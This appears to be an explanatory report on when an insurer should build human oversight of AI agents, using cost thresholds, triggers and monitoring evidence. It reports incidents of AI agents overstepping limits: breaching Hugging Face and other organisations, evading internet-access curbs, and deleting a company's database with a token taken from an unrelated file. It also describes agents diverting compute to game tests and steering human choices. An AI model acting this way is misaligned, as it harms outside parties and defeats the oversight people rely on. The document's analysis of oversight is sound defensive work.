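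An insurer can use the same reasoning. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it will have to oversee AI decisions about injury claims in six months, and a 75% chance that it will have to do so in two years. Under its current plans, it will have done two person-months of preparation by the earlier date and 16 by the later one. An extra person-month aimed at the earlier date is worth 0.25/2, or 0.125, compared with 0.75/16, or about 0.047, for the later date. The next person-month is therefore better spent preparing for the earlier date, even though it is less likely.

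Two differences weaken this conclusion. The insurer knows roughly how hard it is to check a claim, so a logarithm may be the wrong curve. The insurer also decides when its agents start handling injury claims and can wait until its reviewers are ready, while humanity may not control when advanced AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore applies mainly to dates an organisation doesn't control, such as when a supplier withdraws the old model or fraudsters start using AI to forge repair invoices. A developer has less control than the insurer, because a new ability can appear during training before anyone has planned to release it.

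Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the preference for focusing on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early, because if it takes longer, the people preparing for it will have more money and a better understanding of the problem. The note, which its publisher calls rough, concludes that people who can already do useful work should lean towards early scenarios and funders towards later ones, because nobody can spend large sums well at short notice. It also acknowledges that postponing all long-term work would have drawbacks.

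The division is useful for an oversight budget too. If the insurer already employs three adjusters who understand liability, it should have them study the agents' mistakes now. It can hold the money for seven more reviewers until the adjusters' findings show whom to hire.

### Why a late start can be hard to make up

The insurer needs six months to recruit and train its reviewers and doesn't know exactly when it will need them. Let *h* be the monthly cost of having them ready too early and *l* the monthly cost of having them ready too late. Bringing the ready date forward by a month costs *h* if the need hasn't yet arisen and saves *l* if it has. The insurer should therefore aim for the date by which the probability that the need has arisen is

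*h* / (*h* + *l*)

An idle team costs $55,000 a month, while lacking a team when it is needed costs $132,000 a month, the value of its checks minus its pay. The target chance of the need arising before the team is ready is therefore about 29%. If the need is equally likely to arise at any time between six and 18 months from now, the team should be ready in about nine and a half months, and recruitment should start in three and a half. If each missed defect costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, the target falls to about 3%, and the insurer should start recruiting in about ten days. Recruitment should start earlier when training takes longer or missed errors cost more.

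*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a developer that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to finish no more than a year late. In its scenario, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. Even if the developer put all its computing power into this research, it would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available for all its work. If the research were half as productive, the developer would need about 34 months and would have to break one of its promises.

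Gan accepts that later research may be more productive and that less development remains to reduce the value of its results. But waiting leaves the earlier models unprotected, and a later pause can't undo an earlier breach. The scenario's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

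Logs and controls also take time to build, and they usually cost more to add after a system is in use. Before launch, the insurer's engineers might have to connect a log to five tools. A year later the agents may use 20, and other software may depend on the exact format of the agents' output. The engineers then have to change and retest each connection while claims keep arriving. Removing permissions is even harder, because staff will have built routines around what the agents were allowed to do.

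How much a retrofit costs depends on the system. The cost of writing the extra code is probably falling and may be lower next year, because coding agents can already do much of the engineering. People will still have to decide what to record, test the result and change their routines. The insurer might choose the wrong fields for an early log. It can limit that risk by storing the complete record of what each agent did and deciding later how to summarise it, as long as it has the right to keep the customer data.

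The insurer can't create the records retroactively. If it starts logging next January, it will never know which clauses its agents applied this year. If it then discovers that the agents misread one clause, it will have no log to search for the affected claims and may have to reopen all 132,000 payments from the past year, which would cost about $2.6 million at $20 each.

Early records also make rare faults visible. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 will appear about 13 times in a year of records and about once in a month of records. A new model may not share the fault, so the records become less useful for predicting errors, but they can still be used to find and compensate customers the old model harmed.

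*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the planner decided. Some information about AI does arrive that way, such as the price of next year's model. But the insurer will learn how its own agents fail only if it collects the evidence. If it also postpones logging, it will miss some of the information it was waiting for.

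### Do firms spend too little because others bear the harm?

An insurer that looks only at its own costs may do too few reviews. Suppose a missed defect causes $2,000 of harm, but the insurer bears only $600 because underpaid customers rarely complain. By the earlier formula, a review is worth about $48 to everyone combined, but it loses the insurer about 90 cents, so the insurer would stop reviewing.

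*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a less clear-cut conclusion than this simple argument, which suggests that firms always buy too little oversight. In the paper's model, firms give computing power to AI agents, which use some of it for the firm's work and divert the rest to a task the owner didn't authorise, such as scoring well on a test without solving the underlying problem. The more computing power agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everybody. Each firm treats that risk as fixed, because its own agents barely affect it.

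Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes diversion less rewarding for the agent. Pinter first considers the case without the common loss, where firms buy slightly too much verification. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for workers, and wages rise. Each owner therefore earns less from verification than expected.

When Pinter adds the common loss, verification also protects everyone else, and firms don't count that benefit. The benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages, so the model doesn't establish whether firms buy too little verification. But in the model, people would be better off if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification. The better-controlled agents would make up for the lost capacity, so useful output would hardly change, while diversion and the risk of a common loss would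 both fall.

These results describe small changes in an economy with a fixed supply of labour. A single insurer can ignore the wage effect, because its reviewers won't change the national wage. The model treats verification as a general expense and doesn't distinguish human reviewers from automated tests. It also leaves out harm to a particular customer or supplier, which is the most direct reason for an insurer to check too little, so it doesn't refute the simple argument about underpaid customers.

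The size of the common risk is unknown. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a probability of common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. Two of their 36 scenarios implied probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and the estimates vary too much to determine how much firms should spend.

The result about moving money from running agents to checking them is the most useful one for an organisation planning its budget. An insurer with $100,000 left to spend might do more good by improving the checks on its existing agents than by running more agents. Liability rules can bring the insurer's interests closer to its customers', since an insurer that has to compensate everyone it underpays has a reason to find the errors first.

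### What late investment looked like in 2026

Pinter's example of harm to other firms is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

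On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, Reuters, 2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

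A broader pause followed in September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the pause to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but gave no date.

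Reports emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers saw only a short delay, though the work on the shelved model may have cost a great deal.

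Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In a 31 August post on alignment and security, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its remedies included moving engineers to security and safeguards.

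These cases show that a developer can take days or months to learn what its agents have done, that the first victims may be outsiders, and that developers sometimes have to stop productive work while they add safeguards. An insurer could face the same interruption on a smaller scale. If it had to switch off its agents for ten working days, people would have to settle 6,000 claims. At an hour a claim, that would take 120 adjusters the whole ten days, and the insurer may no longer employ that many.

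The incidents don't show that earlier human oversight would have prevented them. Both companies already had staff and procedures for overseeing their models, and no similar developer that invested earlier is available for comparison. Several of the failures concerned isolation and the configuration of tests, which better engineering might have fixed without more reviewers. The companies that look hardest for incidents may also report the most, so a developer with no disclosed incidents hasn't necessarily overseen its agents better.

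The speed and volume of the agents' work make the question harder. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face case had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, a person reading for 300 minutes a day would need about 233 working days to read them all, but the attack lasted three days. More people reading messages probably wouldn't have stopped it in time, but an automatic alarm might have, if someone had the authority to act on it immediately.

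## How can an organisation decide what to build now and what to postpone?

The parts of an oversight function go out of date at different rates, so an organisation can decide about each part separately. Under the two-period rule, it should build a part now if the net loss averted before the next model arrives is greater than *q*(1 − *r*)*I*, where *I* is the part's sunk cost, *q* is the chance that it becomes obsolete, and *r* is its reusable share.

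The table applies the rule to an insurer whose projects are larger than those in the earlier examples. The figures are illustrative, and costs and losses are in millions of dollars. Each component averts a net loss of $0.4 million in the first period.

| Component | *I* | *q* | *r* | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and access limits | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Build now |
| Recruiting and training domain reviewers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | Build now |
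| Review interface built for one model | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.945 | Wait |

The interface costs 1.5 times as much as the logs, but its threshold is 19 times as high because it will probably go out of date and the insurer could salvage little of it.

An insurer that judged all three components as one package would build the interface too, because together they avert a loss of 1.2, which is more than their combined threshold of 1.049. On average, that would leave it 0.545 worse off than postponing only the interface. If each component averted a loss of only 0.3, the total of 0.9 would be below the threshold, and the insurer would postpone all three, even though the logs and reviewers were well worth having.

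If the insurer postpones the interface, it may never build it. The interface repays 0.4 a period, so it would have to last almost four periods to cover its cost. With a 70% chance of becoming obsolete at each model change, it would last less than one and a half periods on average. The insurer would do better to look for a cheaper interface, or one that works with several models.

### Which assumptions would reverse each choice?

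Each entry below changes one number and leaves the others alone. "None" means that no value would reverse the choice.

| Component and choice | Chance of obsolescence | Reusable share | Loss averted | Fall in cost by next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and access limits: build | Above 80% | None | Below 0.05 | More than 39% |
| Domain reviewers: build | None | None | Below 0.054 | More than 82% |
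| Interface: wait | Below 30% | Above 62% | Above 0.945 | None |

The case for hiring reviewers now is the hardest to overturn. Even if the next model were certain to make part of their training obsolete, the threshold would rise only to 0.18. Waiting would be better if none of the training were reusable and the chance of obsolescence were above 67%. The head of operations fears something like this, but the reviewers' knowledge of policies and liability law would have to become worthless, as well as their knowledge of the agents' mistakes.

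Next year's price is the most uncertain number for the logs. Coding agents could plausibly make the engineering 39% cheaper. But the insurer can't create this year's records next year, so it should include their value in the loss averted.

The decision to postpone the interface is less secure than its high threshold makes it look. If the chance of obsolescence and the reusable share were both 50%, the threshold would be 0.375 and the insurer should build the interface now. A supplier's promise to keep its output format unchanged for several years might be enough to shift the estimates that far.

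### Estimating the numbers

Past model changes are the best evidence of how likely a component is to become obsolete. Suppose the insurer has changed models eight times. Its logs remained usable every time, its reviewers needed substantial retraining after two changes, and it had to rebuild its interface after six. With so few cases, a common way to estimate the probability of failure is to add one to the number of failures and two to the number of changes. This gives 1/10 for the logs, 3/10 for the reviewers' training and 7/10 for the interface, the values in the first table. It also keeps the insurer from concluding that logs can never go out of date. An insurer without this history could run saved outputs from two or three older models through the component and see what breaks.

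These chances are per model change. If the insurer expects two changes in a period, each chance *q* becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)², or 19%, 51% and 91%, and the choices stay the same.

The insurer can estimate the reusable share from old invoices. If the original interface cost 1.5 and the last rebuild cost 1.35, it reused 10%. To estimate the share for reviewer training, it can compare the hours spent on claims with the hours spent on the current agents' faults.

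The loss that a component would prevent is usually the hardest figure to estimate, because an incident log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose the log lists 200 wrong payments out of 100,000 in a year, but a careful check of 400 random payments finds four wrong. That suggests about 1,000 errors, five times as many as the log lists. At $2,000 each, they cost $2 million. A component that prevents 40% of this loss saves $800,000 a year, or $400,000 after subtracting the $400,000 it costs to run.

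Four errors are too few to rely on, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 270 to 2,500 errors a year, so the net loss averted could be from −0.2 to 1.6. At the low end the insurer should build nothing, and at the high end it should build even the interface. If it checked 4,000 payments and found 40 errors, the range would narrow to 0.17 to 0.69, which supports all three choices. At $20 a check, the larger sample costs $80,000, far less than the $1.5 million interface.

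### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for components that depend on each other. Logs, for example, prevent little unless somebody reads them. By Anthropic's own account, relayed in a letter to the company from the Office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest of its evaluation incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

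Suppose the insurer's logs would avert only 0.02 without reviewers, and its reviewers only 0.03 without logs, but the two together would avert 0.8. Neither passes its own test, but together they easily pass the combined threshold of 0.104. The insurer should therefore bundle components that need each other and test them together, leaving out of the bundle any component the others don't need.

Dependent components can also fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. It applied to contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, so reviewers never received the conversations that the filters should have flagged. An insurer should be able to switch off a control and still record what happens afterwards.

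The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to losses that an organisation couldn't survive. Suppose an access limit would prevent a loss of 30 with a 0.1% chance of happening in the first period. The limit averts an average loss of 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the rule favours waiting. If the insurer has only 20 in capital, though, the loss would bankrupt it, and the money saved by waiting wouldn't prevent that. The insurer should set a ceiling on the chance of such a loss and buy the cheapest control that keeps the chance below it, whatever the rule recommends.

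That control will often be an access limit. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April, an AI agent doing a routine task in a test environment had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backup in nine seconds. No reviewer could have stepped in that quickly, but a token without permission to delete, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have prevented most of the damage.

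Legal deadlines also override the rule. If a company's hiring software falls under the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, the company must have human oversight by the Act's deadline, even if the oversight never pays for itself. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a post by a firm that sells estimates of AI risk, sensibly argues that calculating the return is still useful, because it can show how to make compulsory review effective at the lowest cost. A company that must meet a deadline with an uncertain tool should choose the version with the largest reusable share.

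Long hiring times change the gain from hiring now. If reviewers take six months to recruit and train and a period lasts a year, hiring now averts only 0.2 in the first year. It also averts another 0.2 next year if the insurer still needs the reviewers, because an insurer that waits will have the same six-month gap then. If the chance of still needing them is 70%, the total gain from hiring now is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34, still far above the threshold. For beginners who need three years of claims work, the gain in the first year is zero, so an insurer that looked only at that year would always postpone their training. It should instead start training them three years before it expects to need them.

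### Starting with a small core

The insurer from the earlier examples, whose agents propose 600 payments a day, could begin with three experienced adjusters instead of ten new reviewers. Each adjuster can do 15 checks a day, for a total of 45. They might use 30 of those checks on the riskiest claims, 12 on a random sample and three on planted errors. After a quarter of 60 working days, they would have checked 720 random payments and 180 planted errors.

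The organisation can use the planted errors to correct the defect rate measured in the random sample. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 25 defects in the random sample, a rate of 3.5%, the true rate is probably about 5%, because they will have missed some real defects too.

This correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first set was so basic that the scores couldn't be used to compare the models. Creating better errors required inserting mistakes and also deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The insurer could likewise remove a policy exclusion from a file instead of only changing a figure.

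The insurer should also plant errors that range from blatant to subtle. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI systems found 57–73% of subtle errors, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. A reviewer who catches 90% of blatant errors and 50% of subtle ones would score 70% on an equal mix but 58% if four-fifths were subtle. The insurer therefore has to keep the mix constant to compare one quarter with the next.

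Where the insurer plants the errors also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and monitors, proposes planting flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity, including work that a person would normally never see. If an AI reviewer flags 55% of planted errors and people catch 80% of those, a test of the people alone would show 80% detection, but the whole process catches only 44%. American airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results they don't know. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers at AI companies. They also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

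An insurer that already knows 5% of its payments are defective should hire all ten reviewers, because starting with a core of three forgoes about $92,000 in net savings each month. Starting small makes sense when the insurer doesn't yet know the defect rate or which claims cause it.

The insurer's contracts can make later changes easier. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting a system, deployers insist on rights to independent assessment and clear duties to retain and disclose data. They also want deployers to define incidents in advance, and to include unauthorised use of a tool even if no data leaks. The insurer could require notice before the supplier withdraws a model, long enough to run the old and new models side by side. The insurer's tools should store both logs and reference claims in a format that doesn't depend on the supplier.

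### Triggers with numbers

In a written trigger, the insurer states what it will measure, which result will lead it to act and what it will do. The numbers below are examples for one kind of claim.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found in 720 random checks | 20 or more | Recruit reviewers for this kind of claim |
| Defects found in 720 random checks | Three or fewer, with no loss above $20,000 that quarter | Halve routine checks and offer surplus reviewers other work |
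| Planted errors caught out of the last 150 | Fewer than 90 | Lower each reviewer's load, retest within a month and postpone any staff cuts |
| Oldest high-risk claim in the queue | Over one working day | Slow the agents and call in reserve adjusters |
| New model, tool or kind of claim | Any | Return to the earlier level of checking until another 720 random checks are complete |
| A leak, or a repeated fault in payments | One | The duty manager stops the agents within 30 minutes |

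The first two triggers use the break-even rates from the earlier examples: 1.6% for keeping a trained reviewer and up to 2.5% for hiring a new one. If reviewers catch 70% of defects, finding three or fewer makes the insurer 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.6%. Finding 20 or more makes it equally confident that the rate is above 2.5%. If reviewers find between four and 19, the insurer should leave the team as it is, to avoid paying to dismiss people and then replace them. These limits assume the 70% detection rate is exact, so a cautious insurer might widen them.

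An organisation needs to plan its response as carefully as its measurement. Pistillo and colleagues divide the time an organisation takes to deal with a problem into three delays: from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to a remedy. When an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot in September, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A rule about who may stop a run, and on what evidence, might have saved much more time than extra reviewers, who would have saved at most three minutes.

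The queue trigger guards against a surge of alarms. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alarms at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, which is roughly the number reviewed at Anthropic. At that pace, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

### What companies do in practice

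Meta has published unusually detailed rules for reducing human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve code changes without a human reviewer. Changes per developer had grown by 51% in a year, and the share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

Many of Meta's AI-written changes come from preset instructions for a particular job, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions qualifies for RADAR only if it has produced enough changes to judge, people have rejected or reversed few of them, and none has caused a production incident in the previous 60 days. Meta caps the number of changes per day at between 10 and 2,000 and permanently blocks some instructions that have caused incidents. A risk model and an AI reviewer then examine each change, and people can still reject it during a delay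 before it takes effect.

Meta later relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The more than 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed were reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and had production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This doesn't establish that dropping human review was harmless, because RADAR selects changes that were already less risky. Adams and colleagues also don't give separate incident rates for the periods before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

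Sixty days without an incident is weaker evidence than it may seem. Instructions that produced ten changes a day would have produced 600 in that time, and 600 changes without an incident give 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below 0.5%. At 2,000 changes a day, a rate just under 0.5% would still mean nearly ten incidents a day. An organisation that copies Meta's rules should raise its caps in steps and wait for new evidence after each increase.

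Meta's divisions can also set their own limits. One relaxed its limit on the risk score for AI-written changes so much that it effectively stopped using the score, and relied on the AI reviewer instead. Adams and colleagues point out another drawback of automatic approval: engineers have fewer chances to learn from reviewing each other's code. They judge the trade-off favourable so far but expect it may change as RADAR approves more.

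Other deployers seem to rely more on judgement. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that the IT services company Cognizant is moving from having humans approve every agent transaction towards having them review the ones its systems flag. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, says the company delegates more "as we trust the system more", but the article gives no figure for how much trust is enough. Without one, managers can't easily tell whether they are delegating more out of trust or complacency.

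AI developers have written policies that set triggers for adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations. The trigger therefore ensures that the leaders make a decision, overseen by a board committee, but doesn't determine what they decide.

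OpenAI used part of its two-week training pause in August to extend its monitoring to more of its systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the extra computing was 20% during development. The changes came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it probably prompted them at least as much as any standing rule did.

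An organisation may also reach a trigger before it has decided how to respond. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic may soon reach a level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its safety policy. The company is considering compulsory human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues' examples of decisions that people might reserve for themselves include weakening the oversight of agents. An insurer could similarly let only a named manager change its triggers, and require a written reason for each change.

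### How such plans go wrong

**Reviewers may approve everything.** Kovrr suggests looking for a rejection rate near zero together with very short review times. This pattern is a useful warning but doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 0.5% of payments were defective, a careful reviewer who caught 70% of them and made no false rejections would reject only about one payment in 280. An organisation can tell careful reviewers from careless ones by planting errors and checking who catches them.

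Even people with relevant expertise risk being swayed by an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how far the agent changed their minds. Reviewers also need protection from punishment when they stop a system and turn out to be wrong. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted by TechTarget, argues that otherwise nobody will stop one.

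**A postponement may have no review date.** The interface in the first table should wait, but that choice would change if its chance of becoming obsolete fell below 30%. If nobody is responsible for checking, the insurer could go without a useful tool for years. The insurer should record the assumptions behind the decision, who will recheck them and when, perhaps in 90 days or when the next model is released, whichever comes first.

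Reviewing only on fixed dates is too slow. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. At the recent pace, time horizons would almost triple between reviews six months apart. OpenAI also has to revise a report when further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. An insurer that upgrades its models often needs to copy this rule more than the six-month review.

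**Managers may count the savings from a new model before testing how much human review it still needs.** They can't work that out from a better accuracy score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 600 payments a day and 20 minutes a check, the difference is almost four reviewers, or about $250,000 a year.

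Tests before launch won't settle the question either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing costs too much for most deployers. The insurer therefore needs to check the agent in live use for a period before it cuts staff.

Keeping five surplus reviewers for those three months costs the insurer $82,500. If it dismisses them at once and the new model turns out to be no better, it spends $220,000 replacing them and loses another $396,000 in net savings during the six months it takes to recruit and train their successors. Keeping them is the better choice if the chance that the new model is no better exceeds about 12%.
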